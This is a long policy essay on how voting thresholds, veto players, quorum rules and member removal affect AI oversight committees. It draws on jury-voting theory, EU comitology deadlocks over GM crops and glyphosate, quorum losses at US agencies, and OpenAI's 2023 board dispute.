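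Real juries and committees also talk before they vote. Coughlan (2000), in *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts*, replied to Feddersen and Pesendorfer with a model that includes communication and mistrials. Gerardi and Yariv (2006), in *Deliberative Voting*, describe the model as one in which members first hold a straw poll and report their evidence honestly if and only if their preferences are close enough. If all five members of a committee agree that three signs of safety out of five justify a release, they can share their evidence, count the signs and vote the same way. Unanimity then gives the same result as simple majority.

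In an example from Gerardi and Yariv, jurors with different standards of proof might hide evidence from each other. Each of four jurors has one piece of evidence, which is right three times in four. Two jurors will convict if the chance of guilt is above 40 percent, and the other two only if it is above 60 percent. When two of the four pieces of evidence point to guilt, the chance is exactly 50 percent and the jurors disagree. A stricter juror who holds one of those two pieces might hide it so that the others see only one sign of guilt and put the chance at 10 percent. Similarly, a member of an AI committee who is keen to release a model could keep a worrying test result to herself.

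Gerardi and Yariv go further and allow any form of discussion before the vote. They prove that all thresholds except unanimity to approve and unanimity to refuse then make the same set of outcomes possible, while unanimity makes fewer possible. Members can agree on a result in discussion and all vote for it. Under a three-vote or four-vote rule, no member has a reason to vote differently because her vote alone can't change the result, whereas under a unanimity rule it can.

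The choice between three and four votes can still matter under this theorem, which is only about which outcomes are possible. Two committees with different thresholds could settle on different ones. *Deliberation and Voting Rules* points out that the proof relies on everyone voting the same way after the discussion, so it doesn't describe a committee that keeps dividing three to two. For that committee, the threshold plainly matters. Gerardi and Yariv also mention earlier models, by David Austen-Smith and Timothy Feddersen, with more limited forms of discussion. In one of them, a committee of three shared more information and made fewer mistakes under majority rule than under unanimity.

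Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey (2000), in *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, tested these ideas in the laboratory with groups of three or six people, who decided by majority or unanimity, with or without discussion. Under unanimity without discussion, people whose own evidence pointed to innocence still voted to convict between a third and a half of the time. For evidence that is 70 percent accurate, the theory predicts that they would do so 31 percent of the time in groups of three and 65 percent in groups of six. The results suggest that people do vote strategically, but less consistently than the theory assumes.

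The groups' decisions fitted the theory less well. Unanimity produced fewer wrongful convictions than majority rule, although the theory predicted more. This is probably because a few people who always follow their evidence have a large effect when everyone must agree. In the committee example with equal costs, one such member alongside four strategic ones would reduce the share of dangerous models approved under unanimity from 18 percent to 7.5 percent. Discussion helped people pool what they knew, but Gerardi and Yariv say that people revealed their evidence less fully than Coughlan's model predicts.

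The experiments therefore support the strict view's claim that unanimity reduces wrongful approvals, though by less than we would expect if everyone voted honestly. They do not support its case on the overall cost of mistakes, because unanimity still blocks many good proposals. The students in these experiments were deciding about coloured balls in a jar and had little at stake. Members of an AI committee may have known each other for years and face pressure from a developer, and either could change how they vote.

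### What an AI oversight body would have to record

An oversight body could replace the assumed figures in these calculations with its own, starting with its members' individual votes. To estimate how often members err together, it would need to know who voted which way in each case, which a tally of four to one doesn't show. Private votes cast before the discussion are the most useful, because agreement afterwards may only mean that one member persuaded the others. The body could keep these first votes confidential for a few years so that members feel free to change their minds.

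The committee would also need to learn which models were actually dangerous, which is harder. Misuse or accidents may eventually reveal that it was wrong to approve a model, but nobody finds out whether a blocked model would have been safe. If the committee relied only on the record of approved models, it would see only its wrongful approvals and would tend to make its rules ever stricter. A limited release to a few vetted customers would provide some of the missing evidence.

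Real cases will also accumulate too slowly. A body would need to see a member vote on about 70 dangerous models to estimate how often she approves them, to within ten percentage points. If one submission in ten is dangerous, that would take about 700 submissions. The body could instead copy Li and Hai's method and mix in test cases with known answers, such as reports on models that engineers deliberately made unsafe. This would work only if members could not tell the test cases from real ones, and it might miss the new kinds of danger that matter most.

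Data cannot determine the cost ratio κ, because it is a judgement about how much harm the public should bear for the sake of useful technology. The founders should set and publish it, since otherwise each member will apply her own. Li and Hai suggest that a body unsure of κ work out a plausible range and check whether the same threshold is best throughout it.

Founders who have already chosen a threshold can calculate how much worse they have implicitly assumed a dangerous release to be than blocking a safe model. With the independent members in the first example, and if one model in ten is dangerous, requiring three votes out of five for approval is the best rule only when a dangerous release is no more than 21 times as bad as blocking a safe model. A founder who thinks it is 100 times as bad should want to require a fourth vote, get better evidence or set a stricter standard for each member.

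## When vetoes cause deadlock, and whom deadlock favours

An oversight body has to revise its own rules as well as judge individual models. It may want to make its safety tests harder, for example, or let trusted developers skip some of them. A high voting threshold makes both kinds of change difficult, so a rule can stay in force even if most members dislike it.

### Changes that every veto player accepts

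The political scientist George Tsebelis (1995) based a general theory of deadlock on veto players, whose agreement is necessary to change the status quo. A veto player can be one person or a body that decides by majority. A change is possible only if every veto player prefers it to the status quo. Political scientists call the set of such changes the winset of the status quo, and if it is empty, nothing can change.

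Suppose a rule for releasing AI models can have any strictness from 0, which allows every release, to 10, which allows none. Each person prefers whichever rule is closer to her ideal. The current rule is 9, and the two veto players want 3 and 7. The player who wants 3 would accept any rule below 9. The player who wants 7 would accept only rules between 5 and 9, because 5 is as far below her ideal as 9 is above it. The winset therefore runs from 5 to 9.

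A third veto player who wants 8 would shrink the set of possible changes to the rules between 7 and 9, and one who wants 9 would rule out any change. One who wants 5 would make no difference, because she would accept anything between 1 and 9, which includes every change the other two can agree on.

The same is true of anyone whose ideal lies between theirs. A person prefers a new rule to the old one if her ideal is on the new rule's side of the halfway point between the two rules. If 3 and 7 are both on that side, so is every ideal between them. In Tsebelis's terms, the existing veto players absorb the new one. Founders who give a veto to a moderate may therefore get no extra protection against change. Absorption is less likely when a body decides several questions together, because someone with moderate views on who may use a model can have extreme views on its safeguards.

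Tsebelis also expects less change when a collective veto player is more united. A divided body can contain several different majorities, and a proposal needs the support of only one of them.

The theory also shows how a committee's threshold affects which rules it can change. Let the five members of the example committee want strictness of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9:

| Votes needed to change the rule | Existing rules that are stuck | What could replace a rule of 10 |
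|---|---|---|
| 3 | Only 5 | Anything between 0 and 10 |
| 4 | 3 to 7 | Anything between 4 and 10 |
| 5 | 1 to 9 | Anything between 8 and 10 |

If three votes are enough to change the rule, three members would vote to move any rule other than 5 towards 5. If the threshold is four, a rule of 3 or 7 survives, because only three members want a stricter rule than 3 and only three want a more lenient one than 7. Under unanimity, the most lenient member blocks every move upwards from 1 and the strictest blocks every move downwards from 9.

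A large council can get stuck in the same way. In the earlier example, the council's 25 members wanted customer limits of 1,000, 2,000 and so on up to 25,000. If every change to the limit needed 17 votes, the council could not change any limit from 9,000 to 17,000.

### Whom deadlock favours

If an oversight body needs four votes out of five both to approve a model and to withdraw one, deadlock keeps new models off the market and leaves approved ones in use. This favours companies that already have approved models, because a rival's model may never get approved, even if it is safer.

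The side that benefits from the default can also wait, because it already has the result it wants. Suppose approving a new model takes four votes, and two committee members are enough to block it. If two members oppose the model, the developer has to offer them something, such as stronger safeguards. If the model is already in use and revocation takes four votes, the developer doesn't have to offer anything as long as two members support it.

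With AI, a frozen rule can also change in effect while its wording stays the same. The AI Act, for example, sets a threshold of 10^25 computing operations. That threshold becomes more lenient if developers learn to build equally capable models with less computing, because it then covers fewer of the dangerous ones, and it becomes stricter if harmless models come to need more computing than that.

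Suppose the committee adopts a rule with a strictness of 5, and technical progress makes it one point more lenient each year. With a threshold of three votes, the members can restore it to 5 every time. With a threshold of four, they cannot tighten it until it has fallen below 3. It reaches 2 after three years, and the member who wants 3 will then accept an increase, but only to a level below 4. Under unanimity, the five members do not all agree to tighten the rule until it falls to 0 in the fifth year, and the most lenient member will then accept only a level below 2.

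The committee would then have one of the most lenient rules possible, though four of its five members want a strictness of at least 3 and nobody voted to relax it. The EU has partly avoided this problem. The Commission can change the computing threshold by delegated act unless Parliament or the Council objects, so deadlock among the lawmakers lets an update through.

### Measuring the power of a veto

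A power index measures each member's influence under a voting rule. Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik proposed the best-known one in 1954. If members join a motion's supporters one at a time, the pivotal member is the one whose vote first gives the motion enough support to pass. A member's Shapley–Shubik index is the share of all possible orders in which that member is pivotal.

In the example committee, whoever joins third is pivotal, so each of the five members has an index of 20 percent. If the three votes must include the chair's, she is pivotal when she joins third, fourth or fifth, which gives her 60 percent. The other four have 10 percent each.

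However, the index also gives each member 20 percent if approval takes four votes or all five, although members can block far more under those rules. In 1971 the sociologist James Coleman proposed separate measures for preventing and initiating action. A member's power to prevent action is the share of passing votes that she could turn into defeats by switching sides, and her power to initiate action is the share of failing votes that she could turn into victories.

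Five members can split into yes and no votes in 32 ways. When three votes are enough, 16 of these pass a motion, and a given member could reverse the result in six of them, or 37.5 percent. The full results are:

| Rule | Member | Shapley–Shubik index | Power to prevent | Power to initiate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | Anyone | 20% | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| 3 of 5, including the chair | The chair | 60% | 100% | 52% |
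| 3 of 5, including the chair | Each other member | 10% | 27% | 14% |
| 4 of 5 | Anyone | 20% | 67% | 15% |
| 5 of 5 | Anyone | 20% | 100% | 3% |

Raising the threshold gives every member more power to prevent action and less to initiate it. A chair's veto takes both kinds of power from her colleagues. It raises her own power to initiate to 52 percent, meaning that she could reverse 11 of the 21 failing votes by switching to yes. But in five of those 11, at least three colleagues already support the motion, so she would only be lifting her own veto.

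These indices treat every split as equally likely and do not account for what members want, so they can be misleading. If the chair is the member who wants a strictness of 5, her veto does not change which rules are stuck, because a majority already settles on 5. If she wants 9, every rule from 5 to 9 is stuck. Her Shapley–Shubik index is 60 percent in both cases. The index is most useful to founders who do not know who will sit on the committee. Once they know the members' views, veto-player theory better predicts what a particular veto will do.

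### Genetically modified crops and glyphosate

The best real-world evidence on deadlock comes from the EU. When the Commission applies an EU law in detail, for example by authorising a product, it often has to consult a committee of representatives from the member states. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) No 182/2011* (2011) sets out the usual method, called the examination procedure. The AI Act uses this procedure, including for the 2025 regulation on its scientific panel.

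The committee needs a qualified majority, the double threshold of states and population described earlier, both to support a draft and to reject it. This is a symmetrical supermajority of the kind that Goodin and List discuss, and it can leave the committee without a verdict:

| Result of the vote | What the Commission does |
|---|---|
| Qualified majority in favour | Must adopt the draft |
| Qualified majority against | Cannot adopt it, but may amend it or appeal |
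| Neither, called "no opinion" | May usually adopt it |

The last row has exceptions. The Commission cannot adopt a deadlocked draft at this stage if it concerns certain subjects, such as tax or the health of people, animals or plants, or if a simple majority of all the states opposes it. The committee's chair, a Commission official without a vote, can then bring back an amended draft or send the original to an appeal committee. There, more senior representatives of the same states vote under the same rule, normally within two months. If they also reach no qualified majority for or against the draft, the Commission may adopt it.

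Deadlock, recorded as "no opinion", is rare in EU committees overall. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017) reported 36 cases among 1,726 votes in 2015, or about 2 percent. The Commission's *Working of committees in 2023* (2024) counted 31 among 2,039. But as of 2017, member states had never reached a qualified majority for or against authorising a genetically modified crop.

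According to the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025), the committee on medicines for human use gave 415 positive opinions in 2024 and never deadlocked, while the committee section on genetically modified food deadlocked on all ten drafts. Part of the difference is that the medicines committee did most of its work in writing, where silence counts as agreement. But a single state can normally end a written vote and force a meeting, so silence still suggests that no government objected strongly. The same countries vote under the same threshold in both committees, so the threshold alone cannot explain the deadlocks. They also depend on how far apart the governments' positions are, as Tsebelis's theory predicts.

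The appeal committee has seldom resolved anything:

| Period | Cases before the appeal committee | No opinion | Drafts adopted afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011–2015 | 40 | 36 | No total given |
| 2022 | 13 | 13 | 11 during the year |
| 2023 | 22 | 22 | All 22 |
| 2024 | 11 | 11 | All 11 |

Adding the last two rows could count some drafts twice, because the 2024 list of crop decisions includes three that the appeal committee had voted on in late 2023.

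According to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission on the Working of Committees during 2013*, a new vote in the original committee on a genetically modified product would probably end the same way, because there is little room to amend the authorisation. An AI oversight body may have more room for compromise, because it can limit who uses a model and what they use it for.

The dispute over glyphosate, a widely used weedkiller, attracted much more attention. Its approval was due to expire in December 2022. Agence Europe's *European Commission will extend authorisation of glyphosate for one year* reported that the appeal committee deadlocked that November over a one-year extension, which the Commission then granted. In October 2023, the states deadlocked again, this time over a ten-year renewal. They met as an appeal committee on 16 November and, according to sources quoted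 in ARC2020's *Commission to Renew Glyphosate for 10 years*, voted exactly as before. The Commission then renewed the approval.

Food Safety News' *EU Commission to renew glyphosate approval after vote deadlock* (2023) lists Spain, Poland and six other countries among the supporters, and Austria, Croatia and Luxembourg as opponents. Germany, France, Italy, the Netherlands and Belgium abstained. An abstention does not count towards a qualified majority for or against, and those five countries have more than half of the EU's population, so neither side could have reached the required 65 percent of the population even with every other country's support.

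Deadlock favoured the companies that wanted glyphosate to stay on sale, but only because the Commission chose to renew its approval. The Commission said correctly that it was "now obliged to adopt a decision", since an applicant has a right to an answer within a reasonable time, but it could have refused the renewal. Before 2011, it had to adopt a deadlocked draft. The current regulation gives it discretion, and under the preamble it should avoid, as far as possible, going against any predominant position in the appeal committee on sensitive subjects. Even with this discretion, the Commission adopted every draft on which the appeal committee deadlocked in 2023. It relies on assessments by the EU's scientific agencies, so this may reflect consistent scientific advice rather than a bias towards applicants.

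The European Parliament had little influence over these decisions. It can object that a draft exceeds the Commission's powers, but the Commission then only has to review the draft and explain what it will do. On 26 November 2024, Parliament objected to eight authorisations of genetically modified crops, seven of which the Commission had already adopted.

### A reform that met its own deadlock

The Commission itself disliked this arrangement. In 2016 its president, Jean-Claude Juncker, complained that governments forced it to decide about glyphosate when they could not agree, and said "that is not democracy". In February 2017, the Commission proposed four changes to the appeal committee:

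- **Abstentions:** only states that voted for or against would count towards the qualified majority, and a majority of all states would have to take part.
- **Ministers:** after a deadlock, the chair could call another meeting at ministerial level.
- **Publicity:** the public would learn how each state had voted.
- **The Council:** the Commission could ask the Council for a non-binding opinion.

The change to abstentions would probably have made the most difference. The three countries that Food Safety News lists as opposing the renewal of glyphosate have about 3 percent of the EU's population. If nobody else voted against it and at least 14 states took a side, the renewal would have passed easily. The weedkiller would still be on sale, but governments would have shared responsibility for the decision.

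The reform was meant to reduce deadlock, but Parliament and the Council could each veto it, and their disagreement blocked it. The European Commission reported in October 2024 that their positions had remained far apart in 2023, and it approved the withdrawal of the proposal in July 2025, according to its *Withdrawal of Commission Proposals* (2025).

The same list of withdrawals includes a 2015 proposal to let each country restrict or ban genetically modified food and feed on its own territory. Such opt-outs can make deadlock matter less, because opponents no longer have to stop a product everywhere. Chemistry World's *EU extends glyphosate use amid political stalemate* notes that countries can already set tighter limits on glyphosate, and that France bans its use in homes and by local authorities. National opt-outs could work in much the same way for an AI model that runs on its developer's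 servers, but they would offer little protection once the developer had published the weights.

The Commission has been less consistent about making votes public. It had proposed publishing individual states' votes in the appeal committee, but it refused requests for documents that showed how states had voted in other committees. In June 2023, the EU's General Court annulled one of these refusals because the Commission had not shown that disclosure would seriously undermine its decision-making. The Commission appealed against the ruling.

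### Do more veto players mean less change?

The EU committees show who gains from deadlock under one set of rules, but not whether adding veto players reduces change. Tsebelis tested this in 1999 using laws on working time and working conditions in 15 Western European countries from 1981 to 1991. Governments whose parties were further apart ideologically produced fewer significant laws, as his theory predicts. This is moderate support at best, because the study covers only one area of policy, and countries that already had good labour laws may have needed fewer new ones.

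The number of veto players is a poor guide to whether a body will deadlock, because a veto player who is "absorbed", meaning that their preferences fall within the range of the others', adds no further obstacle to change. The Independent Institute's review of Tsebelis's 2002 book also notes that many of his claims are conditional. A council in which three moderates have vetoes could change its rules more often than one in which two extremists do.

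Comparing institutions is also hard because the most obstructive vetoes may not last. Ganghof and Eppner (2016) studied institutions, such as upper houses of parliament, that can block legislation outright. They found that countries were more likely to weaken or abolish highly restrictive ones, unless the institution's make-up consistently matched that of the body it was meant to check. Denmark, for example, no longer has an upper house. Surviving vetoes are therefore disproportionately ones that seldom block anything, so studying them may underestimate how much a new veto would block.

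An AI committee's veto could therefore cause deadlock for a few years and then disappear. A company that kept losing to its safety committee would have a strong reason to change the committee's powers or fill it with allies. Ganghof and Eppner also found that coalitions were more likely to form if they controlled a restrictive veto institution. In other words, politicians try to bring a veto player onto their side before it can obstruct them, and a developer would probably do the same.

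### When deadlock is the purpose

The designers of a rule sometimes want deadlock. A rule that two officers must both turn a key to launch a missile is meant to prevent the launch if either refuses. Founders may likewise want doubts to prevent a release if they think releasing a dangerous model would be hundreds of times worse than blocking a safe one. Stable rules also help developers, who may spend years preparing a model and do not want the requirements to change with every new appointment to the committee.

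This is a good defence of some deadlocks, but anyone who benefits from a deadlock can use it. The clearest evidence of whether a deadlock was intended is what the founders wrote about the default when they set the threshold. According to the European Commission's 2017 proposal, the Commission may adopt deadlocked drafts so that EU laws take effect. Lawmakers therefore intended the fallback but not the repeated deadlocks, since they had created the appeal committee partly to resolve them.

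A deadlock can later work against the purpose it once served. Suppose the founders of the example committee required unanimity so that no member had to accept a lenient rule. In the drift example, their rule falls from 5 to 2 in three years. Four members now want a stricter rule, and only the most lenient member's veto keeps the current one in place. A simple check is whether the committee would adopt the rule today, under the same threshold, if it had no rule and the default was to allow no releases. This committee would not, because the member who wants 9 would refuse. A complete ban is much closer to her ideal than a strictness of 2.

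A member who vetoes a model because of a particular risk should be able to name a test result or safeguard that would change her mind. If she raises a new objection each time the developer provides what she asked for, she probably opposes the model for some other reason. Abstentions are harder to interpret than vetoes. A government that abstained twice on glyphosate may have been unsure about the science, divided within its own coalition, or happy to let the Commission take the blame.

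An AI oversight committee could require every member who blocks a motion to record what would change her vote. If the developer later met those conditions, the committee could see whether it did.

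## Quorum, vacancies and the removal of members

A member may block a motion and record what would change her vote, then leave the committee before the developer meets her conditions. Some people think that who sits on an oversight body, and who can remove them, matters more than the voting threshold. Yoshino and Lemos's minimum requirements for AI oversight, for example, cover members' terms, removal and funding but don't specify how many votes a decision needs.

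A small example supports much of this view. Suppose two of the committee's five members favour a release and three oppose it, and the developer's chief executive can dismiss members but not appoint new ones:

| Votes needed for any decision | What gets the model approved | What prevents the committee from revoking an earlier approval |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of members in office | Dismissing two opponents | Dismissing one opponent |
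| Three | Dismissals are not enough | Dismissing one opponent |
| Four | Dismissals are not enough | Nothing, since three opponents are too few |

If the threshold is fixed at three votes, the chief executive cannot win an approval by dismissing members, because the two supporters remain one vote short. But dismissing one member still removes the body's power to revoke. A chief executive who can also choose the replacements can meet any threshold, including unanimity. The number of votes required therefore matters most when the people under review cannot appoint the reviewers.

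### Counting members for a quorum

A quorum can refer to members in office or to members present. If the committee needs three members in office, two of them can hold a valid meeting while the third is away. If it needs three present, they cannot. The founders must also choose between a share of all seats and a share of the filled ones:

| Members in office, out of five | Quorum if a majority of all seats | Quorum if a majority of filled seats |
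|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | Cannot meet | 2 |
| 1 | Cannot meet | 1 |

If the quorum is based only on filled seats, the committee can keep working until its last member leaves, but that last member could approve a model alone. Counting vacant seats as well prevents this, but three departures would then leave the committee unable to act.

Founders may also want to require certain experts to attend, for example a biosecurity specialist whenever the committee votes on a model that could help someone make a pathogen. Suppose each of the five members attends nine meetings in ten, independently of the others. An ordinary quorum of three then fails about once in 100 meetings. If one particular member must also attend, it fails about once in ten, and if two particular members must, about once in five. A sole specialist can also block any decision that requires their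 presence by not attending. Appointing two people in each of two required fields, and requiring only one from each to attend, reduces the failures to about one in 40.

### Blocking a vote by staying away

A quorum can also let a minority block decisions by staying away. If the council of 25 had a quorum of 17, nine absentees could stop all its business, even if the other 16 members agreed. Unlike votes against a particular motion, a boycott also stops urgent business that nobody opposes.

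Even a modest quorum can let a minority block a decision by staying away. Suppose the council has a quorum of 13 and decides by a majority of those present. Six members are travelling, 11 want to overturn an approval and eight want to keep it. The eight would lose if they attended, but if they stay away, only 11 members are present and the council cannot vote.

Under an absolute threshold of 13 votes, the kind of rule Vermeule favours in many settings, the eight gain nothing by boycotting. The 11 still need two more votes, but the opponents can now defend the approval in public, and the council can get on with its other work.

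A boycott also fails if the majority can form a quorum alone. In November 2026, Democrats on the US Senate's commerce committee stayed away from a vote on a nominee to the Federal Communications Commission. According to TV Technology's *Senate Commerce Committee Approves Thumann Severs for FCC Commissioner*, the committee approved her without them.

### Two members and almost 600 decisions

In December 2007 the US National Labor Relations Board had four members and expected to lose two within days. Fisher Phillips' *Supreme Court Rules That Two-Member NLRB Did Not Have Authority To Act* recounts that, as a precaution, the four delegated all the board's powers to a group of three. One of the three soon left. The other two, a Democrat and a Republican, treated themselves as the group's quorum until March 2010 and decided almost 600 cases. The Supreme Court then ruled in *New Process Steel*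 that the two members had not had the authority to act.

The government argued that a vacancy did not affect the group's powers under the statute, and that Congress wanted the board to work efficiently. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected these arguments by five votes to four. Neither party had taken over the board, since the two members came from different parties and had to agree on every decision, but they still lacked the authority to act. A developer that released a model with approval from an oversight body without a quorum could find out two years later that it had never had permission.

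The labour board lost its quorum of three again in January 2025, when President Trump dismissed Gwynne Wilcox. According to National Law Review's *NLRB Has a Quorum* (2026), the board's regional offices continued to hold workplace elections and investigate some complaints, but the board could not issue final decisions until two new members took office on 7 January 2026.

Vacancies can also turn a majority requirement into a unanimity requirement. By tradition, three members of the labour board must agree to overrule one of its precedents. That is a simple majority of the full five-member board, but in January 2026 the board had only three members, so all of them had to agree. Its only Democrat could therefore protect precedents that a full board might have overruled despite his vote.

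### *Trump v. Slaughter*

American law used to protect the members of many such boards from dismissal. On 29 June 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court held 6–3 that Congress cannot require the president to have a cause, such as neglect of duty, to remove members of the Federal Trade Commission. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that the Court overruled a 1935 precedent and that members of dozens of similar commissions now probably serve at the president's pleasure.

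The majority reasoned that an agency uses executive power when it enforces a law against private parties, for example by making rules for them or taking them to court, and that the president must control such power. A federal commission that licensed AI models would use this power, so the president could probably dismiss its members at will. On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court upheld the job protection of the Federal Reserve's governors because of the central bank's distinct history. A new AI commission would have no such history. The ruling concerns federal officials, so it would not stop a company or a private standards body from protecting its own overseers.

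Congress could still require a quorum or a supermajority, as the Congressional Research Service points out. On a commission of five where the president's party holds three seats, that party would need at least one other member's vote to reach a threshold of four. If the president dismissed the other two members, the remaining three could not act. The president could then stop the commission's work but not direct it. Whether that would halt new releases or leave them unchecked depends on what happens by default when the commission doesn't act.

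The Election Assistance Commission, which certifies voting systems, lost all its members less than two weeks after the ruling. According to NHPR's *President Trump cleans house at the bipartisan Election Assistance Commission* (2026), one of its four seats was already vacant when Trump dismissed the two Democrats and the remaining Republican resigned. The White House cited *Slaughter*. The commission needs three votes to act, so without members it cannot oppose the president or carry out his wishes. In 2025 Trump called on it to add a proof-of-citizenship requirement to the federal voter registration form, in an order that courts have largely blocked. Even if the courts allowed the requirement, three new commissioners would have to vote for it, and no more than two could belong to his party.

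### The Federal Election Commission

The Federal Election Commission, which enforces campaign finance law, needs four of its six members to do most of its work. In January 2025 one Republican resigned to join the vice president's staff. Trump removed the Democratic chair weeks later, and another Republican resigned by the end of April, leaving three. A fourth member left that October, and the two who remained were both Democrats.

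CBS News' *Weeks before Election Day* (2026) reports that the commission had closed 180 cases and imposed about $1 million in penalties in the year before it lost its quorum. Since May 2025 it has closed none, and its backlog rose from 154 cases to 307 in a year. It cannot open investigations, impose fines or give formal advice. In July 2026, two members of Congress asked for help to keep AI chatbots from giving voters false information, and one commissioner replied that the agency "cannot proceed".

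By December 2026, the US election commission had lacked a quorum for 19 months, the longest such gap in half a century, according to Political Wire's *Federal Campaign Watchdog Hobbled as 2028 Race Looms* (2026). UA.News' *US election commission without a quorum for 19 months*, relaying American and British press reports, says that 95 cases are approaching the five-year limit for seeking civil penalties in court. If the seats stay empty, some respondents may avoid penalties because that limit has passed.

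Complaints against Trump are among those waiting, though he denies wrongdoing. He nominated two Republicans in February 2026, but by early October the Senate had not held a hearing on either. In November, former Republican commissioners warned that Democrats could hold up the nominees "indefinitely" (Greenwood, 2026, *Former Republican FEC Officials Push Senate to Confirm Trump's Nominees*). Even if both took their seats, the commission would have only four members, and any one of them could block a decision or prevent a meeting.

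Adav Noti, a former lawyer at the commission, told CBS News that it rarely acts quickly on complaints even with all its members. In his view, the larger effect of losing the quorum has been to encourage people to test the limits of the law, because they expect no penalty. An AI developer might do the same if it knew that nobody could suspend its model.

### The privacy board

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which reviews American surveillance programmes, has five seats and a quorum of three. In January 2025 Trump removed two Democratic members, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, and the Democratic chair also left, leaving Beth Williams, a Republican, as the only member. According to The Record, the board could then no longer open or close projects, although its staff could continue work the members had already approved.

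In April 2026 the board nonetheless published a staff report that largely praised a disputed surveillance power, days before Congress had to decide whether to renew it. Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026) quotes a critic who called it "a BethCLOB report". The board replied that it had followed rules for operating without a quorum, which its members had adopted in October 2024 while they still had one. Such rules let the staff keep working, but readers may mistake one member's views for those of a bipartisan board.

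The courts have been too slow to restore the quorum. A federal judge ruled the removals illegal in May 2025, but in July the D.C. Circuit (2025), a federal appeals court, put that ruling on hold. *Privacy Board Dems Say Congress Blocked Firing By Trump* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reports that the appeal was still pending in November 2026. By then one of the two could no longer have returned. Members may stay for up to a year after their terms end, and that year ended for one of them on 29 January 2026 under the judge's order in *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2025). If only the other came back and nobody else had joined, the board would have two members, one short of a quorum.

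### A veto over appointments

The World Trade Organization's Appellate Body lost its quorum because vacancies went unfilled, although no member was dismissed. It had seven seats, and three members heard each appeal. Filling a seat required consensus among the member states, so any of them could veto an appointment. From 2017 the United States blocked all new appointments, complaining that the body had exceeded its powers. In December 2019 the terms of two of the last three members ended, and the body could no longer take new appeals. The final member left in November 2020.

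The Appellate Body could decide cases by majority, but it could not hear them once it had too few members. An appointment rule therefore needs a default outcome, just as a voting rule does. For example, if governments could not agree on a new member of an AI body within 60 days, a majority could choose one, or the chair could draw a name from a list of candidates that all the governments had accepted earlier.

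### OpenAI in November 2023

A body's decision can also fail to last even when the body has a quorum and a valid majority. OpenAI's non-profit board had six members in November 2023: Sam Altman, the chief executive; Greg Brockman, the chair; Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist; and three outsiders, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. On 17 November, Sutskever and the three outsiders, the smallest possible majority, dismissed Altman and removed Brockman from the board. They said that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them but gave the public no examples.

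Brockman resigned from the company that day. Investors pressed the board to bring Altman back, and Microsoft, the largest of them, offered to hire him, Brockman and any employees who wanted to follow. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. Many had money at stake, because a planned sale of employee shares was now in doubt. Sutskever signed the letter too and said he regretted his part in the dismissal.

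Even without Sutskever, the three outside directors were a majority of the four who remained. No shareholder could remove them, since the board chose its own members. But if they had held out, they might have been left in charge of a company with almost no staff. Four days after the dismissal, OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Sutskever, McCauley and Toner left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor and Larry Summers joined him.

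OpenAI's directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but making the dismissal last depended on the cooperation of employees who could leave together and of Microsoft, an investor willing to hire them. The employees and Microsoft were in effect veto players, though the voting rules gave them no role. A different voting threshold would not have made the dismissal last, and a five-vote requirement would have prevented it.

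The case is weaker evidence about safety vetoes. Stokel-Walker notes that an independent review attributed the chief executive's dismissal to a breakdown in trust rather than concerns about AI safety. A block on one model would also be easier for employees to accept than a new chief executive, and some might support it. But a safety committee that expects resistance should explain its decision in enough detail for the staff to judge it, which the directors did not do.

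### What members of Meta's Oversight Board recommend

Yoshino and Lemos draw on their own board's experience to recommend several protections for an AI oversight body, besides binding decisions and public replies to its advice. The body's funding should be irrevocable, so that the company cannot punish an unwelcome ruling by cutting the budget. The body should control its own membership, and its members should serve fixed, staggered terms and be removable only for cause. They also want it to publish its reasons and to apply standards that the company cannot change for its own convenience, such as international human rights law.

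These protections would close several of the gaps in the American cases. Staggered terms slow down anyone who wants to take over a body. If one of five seats becomes vacant each year, a hostile appointer needs at least two years to choose three members, whereas an appointer who can dismiss members at will can do it in a day. A body also needs secure funding, even when every seat is filled. UA.News reports that the Federal Election Commission's staff has fallen from 356 to 255 since 2010, while federal campaign receipts have risen from $5 billion to an estimated $24 billion.

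Yoshino and Lemos also criticise the one-year terms of the trustees who choose most of Anthropic's directors. Short terms are a serious weakness when the company decides on reappointment, but less so at Anthropic, where the trustees elect their own successors. A majority of trustees could still decline to re-elect a colleague they found difficult.

A body that chooses its own members may pick people who share its blind spots. If it needs a quorum to elect anyone, it also cannot replace members once it has lost that quorum. To avoid that deadlock, the founders could let the remaining members fill vacancies without a quorum, or name an outsider, such as a retired judge, to fill any vacancies still open after a deadline.

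By mid-2026 Meta's Oversight Board had issued more than 200 decisions. By the Board's own count, Meta had adopted, in whole or in part, about three quarters of the more than 300 recommendations it had received. This is a respectable record, but Meta loses little money by leaving up or taking down a post. An AI company told to withhold a model worth billions of dollars would have a much stronger reason to resist.

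### Keeping a body able to act

One remedy is to let members stay until their successors take office. The election commission lacked a quorum for most of the 2020 campaign. According to Roll Call's *Senate confirms three to FEC, restoring a full slate* (2020), the Senate confirmed three commissioners that December, who joined three others, two of them on expired terms. Without those two, the commission would have restarted with four members instead of six. The same rule would have kept the WTO's Appellate Body running and made the American veto much less effective.

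Letting members stay until they are replaced helps only when a term ends. Of the four election commissioners who left in 2025, three resigned and Trump removed the other, so this rule could not have kept any of them. It also gives people who like the current members a reason to delay their successors. A one-year limit on the extra time, like the privacy board's, weakens that incentive, but the seat can fall empty when the year ends.

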